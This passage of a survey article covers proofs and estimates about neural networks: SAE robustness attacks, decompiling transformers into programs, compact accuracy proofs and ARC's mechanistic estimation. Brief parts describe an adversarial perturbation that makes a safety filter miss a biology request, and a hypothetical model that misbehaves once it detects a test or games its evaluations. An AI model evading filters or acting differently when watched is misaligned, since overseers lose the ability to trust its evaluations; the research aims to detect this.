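A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at $v_1, v_2, v_3$ because adding a part can break a working circuit. Here $v_1$ works alone, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together do not. If adding parts never breaks a working circuit, one pass through the parts finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of guarantee at once ensures that adding parts never breaks a working circuit, provided that the patches cover at least the input region and the network can reach every combination of patched values.

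To find the smallest circuit of all, they look for *blocking sets*, groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. These sets put a lower limit on the size of a working circuit. In some runs their circuit reached that limit, so no smaller working circuit exists.

Two different explanations of the same network can both be proved correct. In the XOR example, $v_1$ alone and the pair $v_2, v_4$ both give the right output for every input. The first reads $x_2$, while the second combines $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Either circuit is enough to predict the output, but the proofs give no reason to prefer one as an account of how the network works.

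### Proofs about replacement networks

Those proofs cover small image classifiers. Ladner and Althoff use a similar pairing on language models, one layer at a time, to test SAEs and transcoders.

They started by looking for failures. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced words with synonyms and recorded the range of each activation across the edited versions. These ranges form a box around the original activations. An attack then searched the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. To compare the old list $A$ with the new list $B$, they used the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common:

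$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

With one-word edits, the overlap for GPT-2's SAE fell to 0.27 at the worst layer, meaning the lists shared only eight or nine of their 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. GPT-2's transcoder and the replacement networks for four other models did better on one-word edits, with worst-layer overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70. These figures are for the worst point the attack found in the box, which may not correspond to any real sentence, so an actual synonym swap may reduce the overlap less.

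In one example, four of the eight strongest features in a Gemma 2 SAE related to biology when the input was a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. The attack searched a box built from edits such as changing "someone" to "somebody", and found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety filter that relied on those features would miss the request.

Stable features are not enough, however. An SAE that reported the same features for every input would have a perfect overlap and be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the replacement matches the network. An SAE is *δ-equivalent* to the network on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if no coordinate of its reconstruction is ever wrong by more than $\delta$:

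$$\forall h \in \mathcal{H}:\ \lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \leq \delta.$$

For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and the MLP's. An attack shows how large the error can get, and a verifier proves a limit that the error cannot exceed. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven limit for the SAE was typically below 1. Both the attack's error and the verifier's limit rose in later layers, so the SAE does get less accurate in those layers.

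*Verification-aware training* can reduce the error by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the whole range of errors a verifier calculates for the box, instead of only the error on the original sentence. For the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2, this tightened the proven limit by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the reconstruction of unedited sentences somewhat worse. The median limit was still about 50, and the limit was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences.

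A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could ever match its lowest possible score. Even after the new training, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay, but nobody has proved that they will.

Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 rather than the SAE. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the one-word edits. If an edit changes what the model computes, a faithful SAE should show different features. Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence against an SAE, and $\delta$ better measures whether the SAE matches the model.

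These guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the range of activations leaving each layer would have to fit inside the box used for the next one, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small. A faithful SAE can also be incomplete. If none of its features represents pedestrians, the braking rule lacks a variable it needs, even when $\delta$ is small.

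## Recovering the learned algorithm and proving facts from it

Circuits and features usually explain only part of what a network does. For some small networks, researchers have recovered the whole algorithm and written it as a short program. People can then prove things about the program, for example that it sorts every list correctly, without analyzing the weights again. The proof also applies to the network if someone shows that the network and the program always agree, or at least proves a limit on how much they can differ.

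### From if–then rules to transformer programs

Attempts to turn networks into programs go back to at least the early 1990s, when Towell and Shavlik extracted if-then rules from trained networks. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. An automaton does the same with a fixed list of possible states, so it is a natural way to describe a recurrent network. In 2024 Michaud and colleagues automatically converted small recurrent networks into Python programs.

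Transformers work on all the earlier text at once, so they need a different kind of language. RASP, which dates from 2021, is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into their own version of it. If a token is one item of input, such as a letter or a number, the main operations are:

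- `select` scores pairs of positions, which determines how much each position draws on the ones before it.
- `aggregate` uses those scores to average a variable over the text so far.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The translation starts from two variables, which record the token at each position and the position's number. A transformer adds these together at the start, but the program keeps them separate and gives each route through the network its own variable. Huang and colleagues prove that the program's outputs exactly match the transformer's if a fixed rescaling can replace every layer normalisation, a step that normally rescales activations according to how spread out they are.

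An exact translation can be far too long to read, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network corresponds to 56 lines and a four-layer network to more than 16 million. The method therefore simplifies the program, working in stages so that it never has to write out the full version:

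1. It trains a switch for each part of the program, with a penalty for leaving switches on, and deletes the parts that barely affect the output.
2. It tries to replace each remaining per-position function with a simple one from a library, such as "keep only the largest value".
3. It does the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`. An identity matrix, for instance, means "the same token". If nothing in the library fits, it looks for a matrix with few nonzero entries, all whole numbers.

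Both networks trained to find the most frequent character reduce to equivalent three-line programs, which compute how common each character is and favour the most common. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of sample inputs, all of the program's predictions match the network's.

### A program that checks brackets

One of their networks learned about strings of brackets that are properly nested and at most four deep. At each point it outputs the set of symbols that may come next, which can include an opening bracket, a closing bracket and an end marker. In simplified notation, the recovered program is:

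```
shares  = aggregate(every position equally, token)
allowed = thresholds(shares)
output  = sigmoid(allowed)
```

The first line computes the share of the text so far that consists of opening brackets ($a$), closing brackets ($b$) and the start marker ($s$). The next line applies three conditions, and the last one turns the results into a yes or no for each symbol:

- An opening bracket may come next if $a - b < 4s$.
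- A closing bracket may come next if $a > b$.
- The string may end if $a = b$.

The start marker is needed because attention computes averages rather than counts. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the length of the text, including the marker. After "(()", the text has four symbols including the marker, so $a = 1/2$, $b = 1/4$ and $s = 1/4$. Then $a - b = 1/4$ is below $4s = 1$, so another bracket may open. A bracket may also close, but the string cannot end yet.

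These conditions are easy to prove correct for a string of any length. Multiplying them by the length turns $a - b$ into the number of brackets currently open and $4s$ into 4, so the three conditions become the definition of the language.

That theorem is about the program, and the evidence that it holds for the network is weaker. The thresholds are part of a learned function, and Huang and colleagues illustrated the three conditions with that function's outputs on sample inputs. They also measured how well the program and network agreed on random samples, so the network could still fail on some string that the program handles correctly.

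### Where decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs with fewer than 50 tokens and then tested them on inputs with 51 to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, they found networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and they could decompile those networks. They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, like the bracket strings. Networks handled longer strings in 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14. In the other three tasks and three languages, the networks failed on longer inputs and decompilation failed every time.

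Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on tangled heuristics that no short program can express. In support of this view, some of these networks could not be decompiled even when the program only had to match them at training lengths. But a failed decompilation is not strong evidence that no short program exists. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and 12 deep but failed for three, because a fixed rescaling could not replace that network's layer normalisation. Depth three is unlikely to be the only one of these without a simple algorithm.

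### Proving that program and network agree

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, replace the sampled comparison with a proof. They train small networks built from parts they chose to make extraction possible. The tasks are questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether someone has a father or whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps.

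Software first extracts a logical formula and proves that it matches the network on every allowed input. It proves the match by bounding the network's output in each logical case, much as a verifier does. For one network, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. An output of zero or above means yes, so the network computes "there is a $y$ who is the father of $x$" for family trees of any size. A separate check proves that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one.

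Both checks succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on some auxiliary tasks. The "sister" relation was among the hardest. Six of its ten networks made no mistakes on the validation and test data, but only one passed the proof. For the others, the software either found a counterexample or gave an inconclusive result.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic. The checker had the target formula throughout and used it to decide when to stop training, so the approach is more useful for getting a network to learn a known rule than for finding out what rule an ordinary network has learned.

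### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

An ordinarily trained network rarely matches a tidy algorithm exactly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore prove a kind of theorem that tolerates some mismatch:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,\,t) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ \geq\ b.$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $l$ is the right answer and $f$ is a score. If $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem is that the network's accuracy is at least $b$.

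The proof has two parts. Gross and colleagues write a program $C$ that calculates a number from a network's weights, and they prove by hand that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. They then run $C$ on the trained network to get $b$. The calculation is much longer than the hand-written part, so they measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations.

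Two versions of $C$ are trivial. One always outputs 0, which takes no work but is useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most networks. The aim is to use knowledge of how the network works to write a version between these two.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' main example is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million, few enough to check them all. They trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

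The networks all use much the same algorithm. The attention head gives larger numbers exponentially more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. If the input contains 21, 20 and two much smaller numbers, 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 21.

The *cubic* proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the input is 5, 10, 21, 20, the 5 and the 10 could each pull the output away from 21, but a mixture of them cannot move it further than the worse of the two alone. Gross and colleagues prove that it is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. They also assume the worst possible order, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly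 affects these networks. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64 possible numbers) instead of its fourth power.

*Subcubic* proofs go further by grouping together all numbers well below the largest. If the worst member of the group could cause a mistake, the proof counts every input in the group as wrong.

Pessimism of this kind makes the bound much weaker unless the proof accounts for how quantities vary together. Suppose the lead of the right answer includes one term equal to $y$ and another equal to $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding the smallest value of each gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the smallest values. Without this step, the accuracy guaranteed by the basic subcubic proof would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

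The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" are roughly the numbers that a proof must still take from the network by brute force because the explanation does not supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
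| Subcubic, with attention simplified to "larger numbers get more" | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows save little or no computation here because they are designed for a much larger vocabulary.

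The same strategies work on longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

Testing a random sample would take much less work and would also show that these networks are right about 99.5% of the time. But the proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is certain to be right, so it still limits the errors if the inputs come from a different distribution. The overall figure alone would be a poor safety guarantee. A car proven to brake for at least 95% of pedestrians could still miss every pedestrian in fog, if fog is rare enough.

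### Shorter proofs need more understanding

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: checking every input, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. Across the 151 networks, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They did not understand the steps they could not shorten. For instance, they could see that the network copies the number it attends to, but not how the separate matrices do this, so every proof has to multiply those matrices out.

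More accurate explanations also gave better bounds. In these networks, the attention scores are close to a single pattern in which only a number's size matters. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, though the ratio varies between networks. In networks with a higher ratio, proofs that rely on the pattern tended to establish a higher accuracy. For one group of proofs, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

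This makes the bound a useful measure of an explanation, which is less likely to do well on it by luck than on a test on samples. But the bound also depends on how well people write proofs, so a weak bound may result from a clumsy proof.

### Small errors that add up

The fall from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from the part of the attention scores that the simple pattern leaves out. This leftover is the product of four matrices that each look like random noise, and it changes the scores very little. But a short proof is supposed to avoid multiplying large matrices, so it has to bound the product by looking at each matrix separately.

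For one network, Gross and colleagues calculated how much the leftover could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores:

| How they obtained the limit | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out and looking | 1.85 |
| Removing the strongest patterns from each matrix, then bounding the rest with some multiplication | 5.67 |
| Multiplying together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
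| Bounding row differences with no matrix multiplication | 97 |
| Multiplying together the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

In the same units, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the true leftover is harmless. But with a limit of 97, two numbers must be at least 14 apart for a proof to show that the larger one gets more attention. With a limit of 2,732, a proof can never show this, because the numbers only go up to 63.

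The limits that take little computation are so high because they allow for the errors in all four matrices combining in the worst possible way. The errors actually mostly cancel, as random errors tend to. A proof can use that only if it shows why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues could not find a way to show this without multiplying the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand, and that the problem will get worse as errors pass through more layers.

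More labour alone would not remove this obstacle. AI systems that write proofs could do the algebra, but they would still need a short explanation of why the errors cancel, which may not exist.

### Clock arithmetic

The networks that find the largest number have no MLPs, which are usually harder to analyse than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a transformer that has an MLP and adds two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around after 58, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out that such networks represent numbers as waves, but they could only describe the MLP by listing its outputs.

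Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is a whole number times $2\pi/59$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi \ =\ \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The network combines several values of $k$, which helps separate the correct sum from the other answers.

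This explanation gives a limit on the MLP's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The limit is 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, depending on $k$, while the actual error is only 3% to 5%. The limit is higher because it does not account for how rectangles that are too crowded in one place partly make up for gaps next to them. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

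### Combining shuffles

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to decide between rival explanations of how its networks work. The networks take two of the 120 ways of shuffling five objects and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had proposed that such networks represent the shuffles as matrices and multiply them, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) that they sort the shuffles into subsets called cosets and combine those.

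Wu and colleagues found that each account had missed some structure, and they proposed one that combines their observations. To test it, they built an idealised network that follows the new account exactly. This network is so symmetrical that the right answer has the same lead for every pair of shuffles, and a single run is enough to measure that lead. They then put an upper bound on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce it. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can take away at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

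Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all fully accurate. Using the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time that checking every pair takes. For most of the others, the proved accuracy was 0%. When they went back to the weights after these failures, they found 45 networks that depart from their explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires.

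Wu and colleagues never proved an accuracy above 0% from the coset explanation, although it had seemed to do well in experiments that change a network's internal activations. They repeated those experiments on a network that could not work in the proposed way, and the results again seemed to support the explanation. Such experiments can therefore favour a wrong explanation. But a proved accuracy of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, which identifies real structure. Wu and colleagues accept that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

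### Why language models are harder

All these networks learned tasks whose right answers people can already define exactly. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* acknowledges that this helps a lot, as do a small model and access to every possible input. The theorem that Gross and colleagues use allows any score $f$, so in principle it could cover whether a car brakes for pedestrians. But someone would have to define $f$, which again requires defining a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula for the right answer to most of what people ask a chatbot.

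The number of possible inputs is a less serious obstacle than it looks. The proofs for lists of 20 numbers already cover far more inputs than anyone could check individually, because the argument requires checking only three different tokens at a time. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would mean about $10^{14}$ combinations, a large but not hopeless number. But the argument depends on the model having one layer of attention and no MLP, and nobody has a similar shortcut for dozens of layers.

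Huang and colleagues think a whole large language model is unlikely to correspond to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they are more hopeful about individual tasks. One of their recovered programs copies a string by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputting the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same.

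Even if someone extracted such a program from a language model, a proof based on it would have to limit the influence of everything else in the network, most of which would count as unexplained error. With only four small matrices, the worst-case limit on a harmless error of 1.85 can be 97 or more, so a worst-case limit across a whole language model would almost certainly be useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead estimate the typical effect of such errors, which would give up the guarantee.

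## Estimating behaviour from the weights without a proof

A proof about a network has to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way, even if they actually cancel. ARC considers this unworkable for large networks and wants to replace proofs with estimates. Its estimators would calculate from the weights, guided by an explanation in a formal language. They would treat errors as unrelated unless the explanation includes a reason not to, so the result would be a best guess that could be wrong.

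*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this kind of argument a *heuristic explanation*. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody knows of a pattern that makes any digit more common, so 1/10 is the best guess until someone finds one. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

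According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, these explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use them to make good estimates.

### Independence and surprise

The default, called the *presumption of independence*, is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, in the logical formula $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$, $\wedge$ means "and" and each variable is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 1/16 for the whole formula. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain $x_2$. An explanation that points out the shared variable corrects the estimate.

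ARC conjectures that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason like this one, which it calls the *no-coincidence principle*. The main evidence for this principle is the record of mathematics and physics. ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment, with neural networks as the major exception.

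*Surprise accounting* measures how good an explanation is. It adds the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain once you know it. ARC applies it to a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs:

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
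| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate is true for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each "true" output less surprising. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, so at least one of them is true. The best explanation in this case is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. A lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

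### Why sampling misses rare failures

Suppose a car's network fails to brake in one scene in a million, and a tester runs it on $N = 10{,}000$ random scenes. The tester has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the rate as zero. If one failure turns up, the estimate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. If the true rate were one in a billion, the tester would have a 99.999% chance of seeing no failures, so a test without failures barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

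For a small probability $p$, the typical error of sampling, as a multiple of $p$, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

In the example, the relative error is 10, or 1,000%. Always guessing zero gives a relative error of 100%, so sampling is worse than guessing zero whenever $p$ is below $1/N$.

Suppose an explanation implies that the network fails exactly when three internal units are on at once, and that the units are independent. If each is on in 1% of scenes, the 10,000 samples contain about 100 cases of each, enough to estimate each rate to within about 10%. Multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of one in a million, with a typical error of about 17%. But if the explanation is wrong about independence and the units always switch on together, the true failure rate is one in 100, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

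Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that such small probabilities matter mainly because a rare failure can become common when conditions change. For example, a model might behave well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles with that date, but it might detect from inconsistencies that it was being tested. With a good estimator, they could randomise the president's name and other details and estimate how often the model would misbehave across all the versions, without having to find a convincing fake. When an audience member asked how testers would find a suitable distribution, Hilton answered that enough randomisation should produce a convincing version. That is plausible for dates and names, but less so for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

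### The matching sampling principle

ARC's target is the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$, whose input consists of a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. In ARC's formulation, every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ with length $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

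1. $\mathbb{G}_M$ runs in time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$.
2. Its average squared error over random contexts is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \ \leq\ \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the estimator has roughly the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times, and it must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. The context prevents the explanation $\pi$ from simply containing the answer, because a short explanation cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

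ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only a working rule that an estimator may not assume that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer $100/2^n$, because it may not assume that the other inputs also give 1. If the output is always 1, the estimator can reach that answer only with an explanation that shows why.

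The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may be effectively random, and for that behaviour no method can do much better than checking cases one by one. ARC hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network would easily beat sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) made this conjecture in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* and found several problems where it is true, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is satisfied. The original principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling, remains open.

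### Passing statistics through a random network

ARC's most developed estimator starts with the distribution of a network's inputs and calculates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. The two-unit network from the discussion of verifiers, $f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$, is small enough to do by hand. Let $x$ follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). If a ReLU's input $z$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

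$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, z)] = \mu\, \Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\, \varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. This gives 0.40 for the first unit and 0.08 for the second, so $f$ averages 0.32. The answer is exact, and nobody has run the network.

A second layer makes this harder because the calculation also needs the variance of $f$. Assuming that the two units are independent gives 0.41, but the true variance is 0.16 because both units rise with $x$ and partly cancel. The estimator therefore has to track how the units vary together. Even with the right mean and variance, the formula is inaccurate here because $f$ does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly 0 half the time and exactly 1 about 16% of the time. If the next unit computes $\max(0, f - 0.5)$, the formula gives an average of 0.083, while the true average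 is 0.114.

Wide random networks are easier in this respect, because each unit adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated signals and the total comes close to a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use this in a method called *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are statistics of a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. With just the first two orders, each layer takes two steps:

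1. To apply the weights $W$, the method changes the means $\mu$ to $W\mu$ and the table of covariances $\Sigma$ to $W \Sigma W^{\top}$.
2. To apply the ReLUs, it calculates new means and variances with formulas like the one above. It multiplies the covariance of each pair of units by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on.

The second step is approximate, and including higher-order cumulants makes it more accurate. For networks of large width $n$, the average squared error with cumulants up to order $K$ is proportional to $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues prove that, at high enough accuracy and for a fixed number of layers, their best version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLUs.

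At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants, because the errors build up with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the method often loses to sampling, mostly because nobody has optimised the code.

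The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the value exceeds 3. They gave their method about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or about two in a million, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. It beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says more cautiously that the error is "sometimes" under 30%.

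*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports methods competitive with sampling for several other random problems, none of which involves anything a network has learned.

### From random networks to trained ones

Training undermines the method because it can make particular high-order cumulants important. Tracking all of them is impractical because a layer of 256 units has about four billion fourth-order combinations and about a trillion fifth-order ones, although many are duplicates. ARC proposes using the explanation to identify which ones matter. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which it expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of training.

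In earlier experiments on trained language models, an ordinary method worked best. Hilton describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model's top prediction being a particular word, such as "tree". The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The best white-box method, which used the model's final activations, beat plain sampling. But *importance sampling*, which deliberately picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this, beat both.

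In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. As of August 2026, according to Christiano, ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest also started with random networks, which have eight hidden layers, a depth at which the published method works poorly.

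Finding structure is a separate problem. Because someone could scramble a finished network beyond analysis, ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. In the formal version of this plan, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

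No calculation can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so ARC accepts sampling for real-world inputs. It considers this acceptable because nothing has optimised the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. An estimator could therefore learn the distribution of inputs from samples and then analyse the model mechanistically. ARC has spent little time on the details. The estimator would have to separate facts about the data from facts about the model, because if it treated "the model tells the truth" as a regularity in the data, it would be assuming what it was meant to check.

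*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. A car might normally stop because it detects a pedestrian, but stop on one occasion because it recognises the test track. If $C$ is 1 when a detector sees a catastrophe, and $A$ is 1 when the output looks fine for an unusual reason, ARC would train the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\big].$$

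The hard part is defining "an unusual reason". ARC says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly set the problem aside. Someone also has to define what counts as a catastrophe, because better estimates would not settle that.

### ARC's odds and its critics

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to handle real-world data, and to answer questions that researchers cannot answer by sampling. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but sees a "less than 50-50" chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

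One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, which would mean that NP-complete problems have fast solutions. Christiano replied that the two are unrelated. The objection would be strong if ARC had to explain any finished network it was given, but ARC needs explanations only for networks whose training it can watch. An explaining algorithm that keeps pace with training would not have to solve the worst cases, though no one yet knows whether such an algorithm exists.

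Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that a model can behave identically to a well-behaved one on every training input, so both would get the same score if it were based only on that behaviour. A mechanistic estimate could also account for what the model would do on other inputs. This is a good reason to want such estimates, but it assumes that the explanation captures the relevant mechanism, and a model trained to score well might develop mechanisms that the explanation misses.

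A third objection is that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, so no analysis of the weights could reveal it. In answers to other commenters, Christiano accepts part of this. An explanation of a chess program would never contain "it is not trying to win", but the estimated chance of winning would fall in games where the program was not trying. ARC could likewise estimate the chance that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it. For things that people would not notice even if they investigated, Christiano has ideas about how to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, but he calls these ideas "far from a complete story".

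Christiano also says ARC's bet is specific enough that, if it is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to 12 months.

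## Stating a goal without reading the model

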